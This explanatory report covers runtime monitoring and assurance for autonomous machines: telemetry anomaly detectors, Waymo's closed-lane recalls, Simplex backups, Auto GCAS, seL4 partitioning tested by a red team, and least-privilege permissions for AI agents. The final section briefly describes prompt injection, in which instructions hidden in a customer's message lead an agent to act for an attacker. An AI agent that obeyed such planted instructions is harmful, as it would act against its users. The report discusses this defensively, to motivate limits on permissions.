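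A residual also doesn't show whether the reading or the prediction is wrong. The satellite receiver or a motion sensor may have failed, or a strong gust may have pushed the drone in a way the model doesn't account for. And if one fault corrupts both the reading and the prediction in the same way, the residual stays small.

### Learning what normal looks like

Spacecraft have thousands of telemetry channels, which report measurements such as temperature, current and radiation level. Nobody can write a good rule or an accurate physical model for every combination of channels. A learned monitor instead builds a statistical model of past telemetry and scores each new reading by how unusual it is.

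ECOD is a simple method for detecting unusual readings. For each channel, it finds the share of past readings at least as extreme as the new one, then adds the negative logarithms of those shares to get a score. If a temperature is in the most extreme 1% and a current in the most extreme 2%, the score is −ln(0.01) − ln(0.02), or about 8.5. If both are in the middle of their ranges, the score is about 1.4. Because ECOD treats the channels separately, it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as a heater that is on while the temperature beside it falls.

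*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested ECOD and four other methods on telemetry from two European Space Agency (ESA) missions. Three were neural networks trained on anomalies that people had labelled. The other two, ECOD and Elliptic Envelope, learned without labels. The table gives results for four of the five methods on all channels of the first mission, which supplied 84 months of data.

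| Method | Needs labelled anomalies | Share of alarms that were real | Share of anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | Yes | 83% | 63% |
| Multiscale convolutional network | Yes | 62% | 53% |
| ECOD | No | 8% | 43% |
| Elliptic Envelope | No | 0.7% | 46% |

The paper prints identical precision and recall for the fifth method on both missions, which looks like a copying error.

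The graph attention network, which learns how channels affect one another, did best, but it missed more than a third of the anomalies. A system that relied on it alone would therefore have a coverage of at most 63% for anomalies like these. ECOD raised about 12 false alarms for every true alarm, and Elliptic Envelope raised more than 140.

These differences are probably real, but their size is uncertain. The labelled methods used a reading every 30 seconds and the unlabelled ones used a reading every ten. Nguyen and colleagues report 98% accuracy for the graph attention network, but their definition of accuracy, which counts whole events, should give about 56%. They may have scored the networks reading by reading, which would make the two groups hard to compare.

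The ranking also depended on which channels were used. On a subset of six channels from the same mission, the graph attention network caught about 1% of anomalies, while ECOD caught 25%, and 60% of its alarms were correct. An operator therefore could not safely choose a monitor based on results from another operator's spacecraft.

A new spacecraft has no history of faults to label, which is a problem for monitors that learn from labels. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no labels and starts work in the second month of a mission. It retrains every month and adjusts its alarm threshold using the statistics of extreme values. Its F0.5 score, which combines the two percentages in the table but gives more weight to avoiding false alarms, was 0.700 on one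 ESA mission and 0.698 on the other. A monitor whose alarms were right 75% of the time and that caught 55% of anomalies would score about 0.70. The graph attention network scored 0.78, so a method without labels may come fairly close, although the two papers' test conditions differ.

Monthly retraining can make the monitor miss a part that is wearing out slowly. Each month's data will look much like the last, so the monitor may come to classify the decline as normal.

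### Images unlike the training data

In cars and aircraft that use cameras, the neural network that interprets the images may also give a confident answer about a scene it cannot handle. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three checks that researchers often confuse, and applies them to a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft.

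One check is whether the aircraft is within its *operational design domain*, the conditions the system was designed for, such as certain weather, light and approach angles. Another is whether the image is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike those in the training data. The third is whether there are signs that the network is about to get the current image wrong.

The checks can disagree because a network may perform well on a runway unlike any in its training data and may fail on one that looks ordinary. Dario and colleagues therefore treat unfamiliarity as only a rough guide to error.

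Monitors can measure an image's unfamiliarity in several ways. Some examine the image before it reaches the main network. Others use a second network that has learned to compress and rebuild ordinary images, and treat a poor reconstruction as a warning. Others measure activity inside the main network, or how confident its answer is. Confidence is the easiest to obtain, but these networks are often highly confident when they are wrong.

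*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines two monitors for automated vehicles. One compares the outputs of different AI perception models and reports disagreements, and the other flags new objects and familiar objects behaving in unfamiliar ways. Both worked in an initial qualitative evaluation, but it produced no rate of missed scenes or false alarms, and the researchers had not yet validated the automatic switch to a fallback. This is much weaker evidence than the telemetry results. Comparing models also can't detect an error when both models make the same mistake.

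### When nobody can dismiss an alarm

A monitor that checks once a second makes 86,400 checks a day. If 0.1% of them wrongly produce an alarm, that is about 86 false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once every 100 days, there will be about 8,640 false alarms for each real fault, even if the monitor catches every fault. To limit false alarms to one a year, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 32 million checks.

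Error rates of 0.1% are plausible. Nguyen and colleagues set the alarm threshold for ECOD and Elliptic Envelope so that about one in 1,000 readings in their validation data would exceed it. With a reading every ten seconds, about nine readings a day would exceed the threshold if later data resemble the validation data.

A simple way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several bad checks in a row, but this may help little because errors are rarely independent. If they were, three in a row would happen once in a billion checks, or about once in 32 years. But low sun shining into a camera for ten seconds can spoil ten checks in a row, so three consecutive errors may be almost as common as one.

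Waiting for more readings also delays detection. With the cumulative-sum test from the table, a constant residual of 4 metres sets off the alarm at the third reading. Doubling the threshold to 10 metres makes false alarms rarer but delays this alarm to the sixth reading, which is too late if the drone will hit something after four seconds.

An operator in a control room can check a doubtful alarm and dismiss it, perhaps within a minute, but an alarm on an unattended machine triggers an action directly. If each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 driverless cars stopped needlessly once a month, the fleet would make about 33 unexpected stops a day, some of them in live traffic. Raising the alarm threshold enough to prevent these stops makes real faults harder to detect in time, and no person is there to notice the ones the system misses.

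Spacecraft researchers tend to favour fewer alarms. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) explains that telemetry benchmarks give extra weight to avoiding false alarms because needless interventions use up limited resources. That makes sense when engineers investigate each alarm, but less sense as a general rule for a craft that must act by itself, because the right balance depends on what the alarm triggers. Switching to a spare radio after a false alarm does little harm, while entering safe mode can mean losing days of work.

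Designers can therefore use different thresholds for different responses. A car might slow down after a slightly suspicious reading but stop only on strong or lasting evidence. Designers can also match the waiting time to the danger. Perseverance, standing still on Mars, could wait 100 seconds before switching radios, but a shuttle bus 1.8 seconds from a kerb has to react at once. On any machine, low thresholds also carry the risk that an attacker will set off alarms on purpose.

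### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's recalls in 2026 involved the opposite problem, in which cars kept driving because their software did not respond to a change in the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, describes the events. On 11 April a Waymo drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

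On 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software improved the cars' recognition of construction zones and made them slow down when they detected they might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driving without a human driver had the update.

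It did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

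Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the entry of three Waymos into a closure on Highway 101 to 5 November. The recall papers describe what may be the same event but date it to 9 November. If it is the same event and the earlier date is correct, it happened before the update and is not evidence of whether the update worked. If the later date is correct, or these were separate events, three cars entered a coned-off lane within days of the update.

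California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November because its cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The department also cited a Waymo that tried to pass police cars during a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. Hogan did not know what the first one was, but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

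Waymo soon suspended freeway driving nationwide, and the suspension is still in place. On 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy and that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. An owner who cannot make a system reliably detect a dangerous condition can still keep the system away from places where that condition arises.

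A coned-off lane is a hard case for all the monitors described above. A rule against driving in closed lanes needs an input that marks the lane as closed, so if the perception software misses the closure, the car appears to be obeying the rule. A prediction-based monitor may not raise an alarm, because the car is moving as commanded. Cones and road signs are common, so a monitor that flags unfamiliar images may not flag this one. The remaining option is to check for errors by the particular network, but those checks are the hardest to build.

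Poor recognition may not explain every event, however. Waymo attributed the May incidents to failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards. In the latter case, the car may have detected the cones and still made a bad decision, which a better detector would not have prevented. The recall report does not break down the seven cars by cause.

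The number of incidents is small for a fleet of this size, but calculating coverage would also require the number of closed lanes the cars correctly avoided. The incident count may also be too low, because a car that does not recognise a closure will not report it, and the company has to learn of the mistake from another source. The incidents were not independent either. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day in May, and cars with the same software are likely to fail together when they meet the same arrangement of cones.

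### What a monitor needs

According to Neogi and colleagues, a monitor is worth having only if engineers can state clearly which property it checks and demonstrate that it checks that property correctly. The monitor should be independent of the system it watches and interfere with it as little as possible. Engineers must have stronger evidence for the monitor than for the system. They must also provide and verify an action that keeps the system safe or returns it to safety.

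To be independent, a safety monitor needs separate data as well as a separate computer. In NASA's test design for a small drone, the safety functions run separately from the commercial autopilot, which protects them if the autopilot crashes. But a monitor that uses the same false satellite position as the autopilot will make the same mistake. For Waymo's cars, a list of planned roadworks would be a more independent source than a second program using the same cameras. The company's June measures included better identification of planned construction zones, which fits the Phoenix events well. A list would not help with a police traffic break or with cones that a crew has just moved.

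The demand for stronger evidence is hard to meet with a learned monitor. Dario and colleagues note that neural networks have no straightforward alternative for complex vision tasks. A monitor for such a network will therefore often be another network, which is no easier to verify. It may still catch many errors, but its owner has less basis for estimating how many it will miss. Where a simple measurement is available, such as a distance measured by radar, a written rule is easier to defend.

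A monitor also needs to handle missing information sensibly. Waymo's other recall of 19 November followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal, the car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. An officer who is out of view may still be there, so a monitor that treats losing sight of the officer as proof that the officer has left will cancel its own warning.

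A recall from May most clearly shows the need for an effective response after detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on faster roads, a Waymo might detect a flooded lane that may be impassable and slow down but not stop. A test that counted only detections would have recorded this as a success.

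## Switching control to a trusted backup

In April 2026, a YFQ-42 Dark Merlin, a prototype uncrewed fighter built by General Atomics, crashed because of a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Engineers can rarely rule out such faults by testing, especially if the controller is a neural network or they update its software often. *Runtime assurance* lets them use such a controller anyway. A trusted monitor checks the controller during operation. If the monitor detects danger, it can override the controller or hand control to a *backup controller*, which is usually simpler and better verified.

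### How Simplex works

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and a later paper by Sha summed up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it, the system repeats a short cycle, often many times a second:

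1. The main controller, which nobody has fully verified, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command on. If not, the switch sends the backup's command instead.

The check doesn't depend on how the main controller chose its command, so engineers can replace the main controller with a new version without verifying the monitor and the backup again. The main controller can even be a human pilot.

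Designers must also decide when to return control to the main controller. If it regains control as soon as the danger has passed, it may repeat the same mistake, and control may flip back and forth, wearing out the brakes or motors. A "latched" design avoids this by leaving the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed delay or, if someone can reach the machine, a manual reset.

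### The last moment for recovery

The monitor has to distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that are *recoverable*, meaning that the backup can keep the system in acceptable states from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second towards a stationary lorry and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate:

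20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres

If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers another 4 metres, so the monitor must order full braking while the lorry is at least 44 metres away. The table shows what happens if it orders braking later.

| Distance when the monitor orders braking | Distance left when braking starts | Speed on reaching the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 44 m | 40 m | 0 (the car just stops in time) |
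| 40 m | 36 m | 6.3 m/s |
| 20 m | 16 m | 15.5 m/s |
| 10 m | 6 m | 18.4 m/s |

A monitor that checked only for present danger, such as a gap of less than 10 metres, would correctly raise an alarm, but the car would still hit the lorry at 92% of its original speed. If the monitor's only flaw were that it did not account for the delay, the car would hit the lorry at 6.3 metres a second, or about 23 kilometres an hour.

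The monitor must also allow for what the main controller might do before the brakes respond. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during those 0.2 seconds, it needs about 45.7 metres to stop.

The backup's capabilities determine which states are recoverable. At 30 metres this car can no longer stop in time, but a backup that could also steer might get round the lorry. A more capable backup gives the main controller more freedom, but it is harder to verify.

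The monitor's prediction also has to end in a state where the system can safely remain. A prediction that covers only the next five seconds could miss a crash just after that. A car can stop, although whether that is safe depends on where it stops. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup might end by circling clear of the terrain. For simple machines, engineers can calculate all the recoverable states in advance. For complex ones, the monitor usually simulates the backup's path during operation. This is easier, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

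### Proving that the switch comes in time

In the 2024 NASA paper *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues verified the general Simplex scheme with a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their proof treats the main controller as a black box, so it holds for a neural network as well as for ordinary software.

To apply the result to a particular machine, engineers must show that it starts in a safe state and that no command from the main controller can break the safety rule between two checks. They must also show that whenever a check fails, the backup can take over from the machine's current state and maintain the safety rule for as long as the backup runs. The main controller can issue any command, but the proof depends on physical limits on the commands' effects, such as a maximum speed.

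One of the paper's three examples, much like the car and the lorry, is a drone that follows another and must not get too close. The trailing drone brakes when the gap falls below a threshold that depends on the two drones' speeds, the braking rate and the time between checks. With a closing speed of 20 metres a second, braking at 5 metres per second squared and a check every 0.2 seconds, the threshold should be 44 metres plus the required spacing. The paper's printed formula gives 39.9 metres plus the spacing, which is too short even with no delay, because braking alone takes 40 metres. It appears to count the 0.2-second delay as braking time. A proof of that formula should fail, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in the computer-checked files, but an engineer who copied the printed formula would build an unsafe drone.

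Another example is a fixed-wing drone that must stay inside a circular area. The main controller may fly freely in an inner circle, and the backup turns the drone back towards the centre when it enters the surrounding ring. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance the drone can fly between checks plus the diameter of its turn. If the drone flies at 30 metres a second, is checked every half second and has a turning radius of 100 metres, the ring must be at least 215 metres wide.

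These proofs cover every command that a neural network might give, which testing could never do. But the proofs apply only to equations that describe a drone. Slagel and colleagues state that they do not address the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in an industrial system.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. In the car, passengers would feel no braking and then full braking. A gentler method starts earlier and changes the main controller's command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues call it active set invariance filtering. It uses a *control barrier function*, h(x), where x is the system's state. The function is zero or positive in recoverable states and negative in all others.

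For the car, ignoring the delay, h is the distance to the lorry minus the stopping distance. At 20 metres a second and 60 metres from the lorry, h is 60 − 40 = 20 metres. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the margin h changes, and α (alpha) is a positive number that the designer chooses. If α is 0.5 per second and h is 20 metres, the margin may shrink by at most 10 metres a second. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of shrinking also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

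The filter picks the permitted command closest to the main controller's. The table shows the result when the main controller commands a steady 20 metres a second. Each row is a separate situation, because a car that began braking at 60 metres would be slower by the time it reached 40 metres.

| Distance to lorry | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Filter's command | Simplex's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
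| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² | Hold speed | Hold speed |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | Hold speed | Hold speed |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | Brake at half strength | Hold speed |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | Brake fully | Brake fully |

A larger α makes the filter act later and more sharply. With α at 1 per second, the car could still hold its speed at 60 metres.

The method works only if at least one permitted command always exists, which depends on the choice of h. If h were only the distance to the lorry, a car 30 metres away and travelling at 20 metres a second would be allowed to close the distance by at most 15 metres a second. It would already be closing by 20, and no brake can change a car's speed instantly, so no command could satisfy the rule. Including the stopping distance in h avoids this problem, because full braking then always satisfies the rule. Finding such a function for a machine with dozens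 of changing quantities is much harder, and Hobbs and colleagues call it the key challenge of the method.

### Checking the backup's plan during operation

Proving in advance that a backup is safe can also be hard, and the best available backup may itself be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that removes the need for that proof by checking each of the backup's plans during operation.

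At each step, the main controller proposes one command. The backup then produces a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state where the machine can safely stay. A trusted checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the checker stores it and the machine carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the machine carries out the next command from the last plan that passed. If the machine starts with a safe plan and the checker is correct, the machine always has a safe plan to follow, however badly the two controllers perform.

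Mehmood and colleagues tested this in simulations of F-16 fighters that start on a large circle and fly towards its centre. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. With the networks alone, two of three aircraft came within 175 feet of each other, well below the usual 500-foot limit for a near collision. When the checker enforced a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet, and in a run with 15 aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet. The checker also reduced unnecessary manoeuvres. In a run with four aircraft, the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart, while the full system let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their planned routes.

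These runs show that two unreliable controllers can make a safe system, but the conditions were favourable. The checker used the same equations as the simulated aircraft and planned for all the aircraft together, whereas a real aircraft may meet others that it does not control. The check could also be too slow. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If one processor had to simulate 15 aircraft in turn, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. If the check ran out of time, the aircraft would remain safe, but they would follow old plans instead of flying their missions.

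### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The strongest evidence from real operations comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since late 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot is the main controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

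The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began this manoeuvre now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. It takes over when the predicted path touches the buffer, and returns control once the aircraft is clear. The pilot can override the system at any time.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, noticed the danger in time but could only order the student over the radio to recover, and did so three times with no effect. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

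Lockheed Martin credits the system with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that it saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Two of the F-16 saves happened in January and July 2020. According to the Air Force Safety Center, cited in Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped, but would have acted too late to prevent a crash on their own. This is good evidence that the system, not the pilots, prevented those crashes.

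The number of saves isn't enough to calculate the system's coverage, which also depends on how many aircraft crashed despite it. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these F-16 crashes. Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that runs its fighters, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure. If those tests were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate would very probably be below 0.2%. The lower figure of 98% may still be realistic, because pull-up tests don't necessarily cover every situation in which the system should start a pull-up.

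The developers worked hard to prevent needless activations. A pilot told researchers during development that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the developers decided not to count an activation as a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system therefore has a 1.5-second window in which it can save an unconscious pilot without annoying an alert one. This is evidence of careful design, but a count of false pull-ups per thousand flying hours would be better evidence of how well the system works.

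The requirements for Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. For example, the system must not activate during a landing or while the aircraft is refuelling in the air. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of it.

Other operators are adopting the ground collision avoidance system. The F-35 has had it since 2019. According to Aviation Week, the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. Israel's F-16s will receive it soon, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

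The record is less informative about uncrewed machines. After preventing a crash, Auto GCAS returns control to a pilot who has usually regained consciousness and knows that something went wrong. On an uncrewed aircraft, it would return control to the same software that had just flown the aircraft towards the ground.

### What the aviation standard asks for

Work on Auto GCAS led NASA researchers to a broader design with several monitors. Hook and Skoog recount in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* how the American aviation regulator's interest in that design led to an industry standard. The standards body ASTM International published it as F3269 in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The standard is intended for drones whose software is too complex or too poorly documented for the usual certification, though it may also suit crewed aircraft.

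ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) requires four trusted parts around the untrusted controller. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, one or more recovery functions can take over, and a switch selects which output the aircraft follows. The designer sets limits that the aircraft must never cross and a threshold that triggers the switch to a recovery function before the aircraft reaches them. If the aircraft crosses a limit, the standard counts this as a failure of the whole protective system, even if the untrusted controller gave the bad command.

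According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, two requirements make the standard strict. First, the trusted parts need the same level of assurance that the untrusted controller would have needed without them. If a controller's failure could destroy the aircraft, its monitor and backup must therefore meet the most demanding level. Second, every condition in which the controller may operate needs a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid flight in those conditions. ASTM uses "coverage" to mean the conditions that have both, rather than the share of dangerous faults that a layer catches.

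NASA and ASTM give different advice on how much work the main controller still needs. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to the usual design checks but warns designers not to use it to make up for a poor controller. NASA's *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) says the usual obligations still apply to the main controller.

The formula for harm, λ(1 − *c*), supports NASA's position. If a careless design makes the main controller give dangerous commands 100 times as often, harm also occurs 100 times as often with the same backup. However, a proof that no command can cause harm would make *c* equal to 1, and the quality of the main controller would then affect only performance. The disagreement is therefore about how far the proof's assumptions hold in practice.

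### When the safety rule leaves something out

A backup protects only against what the safety rule forbids. A driverless car can avoid every collision and still enter a closed area, skip a place it has to visit or run out of fuel. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in a driving simulator by introducing faults into the car's high-level commands. They compared six methods, with 108 runs for each.

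| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Collision avoidance program (ORCA) | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Look-ahead monitor, driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Mission rules, checked in the present state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Mission rules and driving safety, with look-ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

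The methods that cover only driving safety scored zero because they had no mission rules to check. Both methods in the last two rows had mission rules, but the one that checked only the present state saved no missions on balance, although it intervened 30 times per run. By the time the car had broken a rule, it was usually too late to complete the mission. As with braking, the monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Looking one step ahead gave 52% success and looking four steps ahead gave 72%, but looking eight steps ahead added almost nothing more.

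The improvement from 44% to 73% is too large to be chance, since the margins of error are about nine and eight points. In a smaller test with a neural network as the main controller, success also rose, from 28% to 75% over 36 runs per method. But the simulator is simple, and the tests used only three arrangements of the checkpoints the car had to visit.

Evidence on needless interventions is much weaker. In runs without faults, the new method wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. All the completion rates in that test are multiples of one sixth, which suggests the test used only six runs per setting. Some of those missions failed even without a fault, so the method may have had less room for improvement than the 44% figure implies.

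The new method still failed in 30 runs. In all 30, the backup took over but could not save the mission, and in 24 the car also broke the driving safety limits. The monitor raised its alarm late or not at all in only nine runs. The backup could only keep the car in its lane and slow it down, which doesn't help when the car has missed a turning or is in dense traffic. A better monitor would have helped in some of these runs, but most would have required a more capable backup.

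Adding rules can create conflicts. A drone that climbs to avoid a hill may leave its permitted airspace. Hook and Skoog's design gives priority to the danger with the worst consequences and places human life above the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a drone that handles one danger at a time may break one rule while obeying another. A single system that considers all dangers together can find a better response, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

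### Wrong readings, wrong models and weak backups

Even a monitor with a complete rule can fail if its information is wrong. Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain map, according to AFRL. If the position is wrong, the system may compare the aircraft's path with the wrong terrain. False readings can also make the backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe the risk that, after a failure of the navigation sensors, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore does not activate if it detects a fault in any equipment it depends on. This is sensible with an alert pilot on board, but an uncrewed aircraft would lose its backup when its main controller might be receiving the same bad data.

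The model used for predictions can be wrong too. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 71 metres to stop, including the delay. If the monitor still uses a figure of 5 metres per second squared, it will trigger braking at 44 metres, and the car will hit the lorry at 12.6 metres a second even though every component worked as designed. Designers can assume the road is always wet, but then the car will brake far too early on dry days. They can also have the car estimate its grip as it drives, but then safety depends on the estimate.

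The backup has to work from whatever state the machine is in when control switches. Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the backup is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might activate it. Auto GCAS does not fully meet this recommendation, because it does not activate when the aircraft is flying too slowly to complete the pull-up. It warns the pilot instead, which would not help on an uncrewed aircraft.

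Damage can also make a backup weaker than its designers assumed. Brat and Pai recommend that any condition that disables the main controller should leave the monitor and the backup working. Separate computers and software help, but in most cars both controllers would use the same brakes. If half the braking force is lost, the car needs 84 metres to stop with either controller.

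## Limiting what a faulty or compromised system can reach

A backup controller is no use if the fault that disabled the main controller has spread to the backup. *Containment* means limits that stop a fault or compromise in one part from reaching others. Engineers set these limits in advance. Because the limits apply whether or not a monitor has noticed a problem, they can reduce the harm from faults and attacks that detection misses.

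### Separate partitions

A drone may run its flight control, navigation and camera software on one computer to save weight. A fault in the camera software could then overwrite the flight control software's memory or use up the processor's time. *Partitioning* prevents both by giving each program its own area of memory and a fixed share of processor time. The hardware blocks any attempt by a program to write outside its area. In a cycle of 100 milliseconds, flight control might have 40, navigation 30 and the camera 20, with 10 to spare. If the camera software gets stuck in an endless loop, it wastes only its own 20 milliseconds, and the flight control software still runs ten times a second.

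Partitioning does not protect against the loss of something all the programs share, such as the power supply. Partitions also have to exchange some data, and false data can travel through a legitimate channel. If the navigation software uses camera pictures to estimate the drone's position, a compromised camera partition can send it false pictures without breaking any barrier. All the partitions also depend on the *kernel*, the program that enforces them, so a single flaw in the kernel can remove the separation between them.

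### The red team and the helicopter

DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, worked on the problem of the kernel in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Kevin Hartnett's 2016 article in Quanta Magazine, "Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed", reports that at the start of the project a *red team*, a group of experts who attack a system to test it, could have easily taken over the helicopter.

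Engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer software around seL4, a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of code. The kernel's developers had proved, with a computer checking the proof, that the code does what its specification requires. They had also proved that a program in one partition cannot change another partition's memory unless the design permits it. Much of the helicopter's other software, including the Linux operating system in the camera's partition, had no such proof.

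In the summer of 2015, the red team attacked from inside one partition. According to Hartnett, they had six weeks and more access than a real attacker could expect. They could act freely within that partition but could not break out of it to reach flight control or otherwise disrupt the helicopter's operation. "Formally Verified Software in the Real World" (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a later test, in February 2017, in which the helicopter flew a course in Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the safety pilot never touched the controls.

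Six weeks without a breakout is modest evidence by itself, because a more skilful team might have succeeded. The proof is stronger evidence because it covers every program an attacker could run in the partition. But it assumes that the processor works as its makers describe and that engineers have set up the partitions correctly. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in many common processors that let one program read another's data, so the first assumption can fail when the goal is to keep data secret. The red team's exercise also started inside the computer, so it did not test whether an attacker could jam the helicopter's radio, feed it false satellite signals or tamper with its hardware.

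### Minimum permissions

An AI agent does most of its work through other systems, such as e-mail, databases and payment services, so permissions are the usual way to limit it. Under the principle of *least privilege*, each program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that answers questions about deliveries needs to read orders but not to delete them. If an attacker hides instructions in a customer's message and the agent follows them, the attacker can do only what the agent has permission to do.

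Agents often pass work to other agents, which makes it harder to keep track of who may do what. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that authority should only ever shrink along such a chain. The last agent's permissions are the overlap of all the sets of permissions before it:

P = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ P₃

Suppose an employee is allowed to read orders, issue refunds and send e-mail. The employee lets a planning agent read orders and issue refunds. The planning agent hands part of the job to a second agent, whose own account can read and delete orders. For this job, the second agent can only read orders, because that is the only permission the employee and both agents share. A system that checked only the second agent's account would let it delete orders on behalf of an employee who isn't allowed to delete them.

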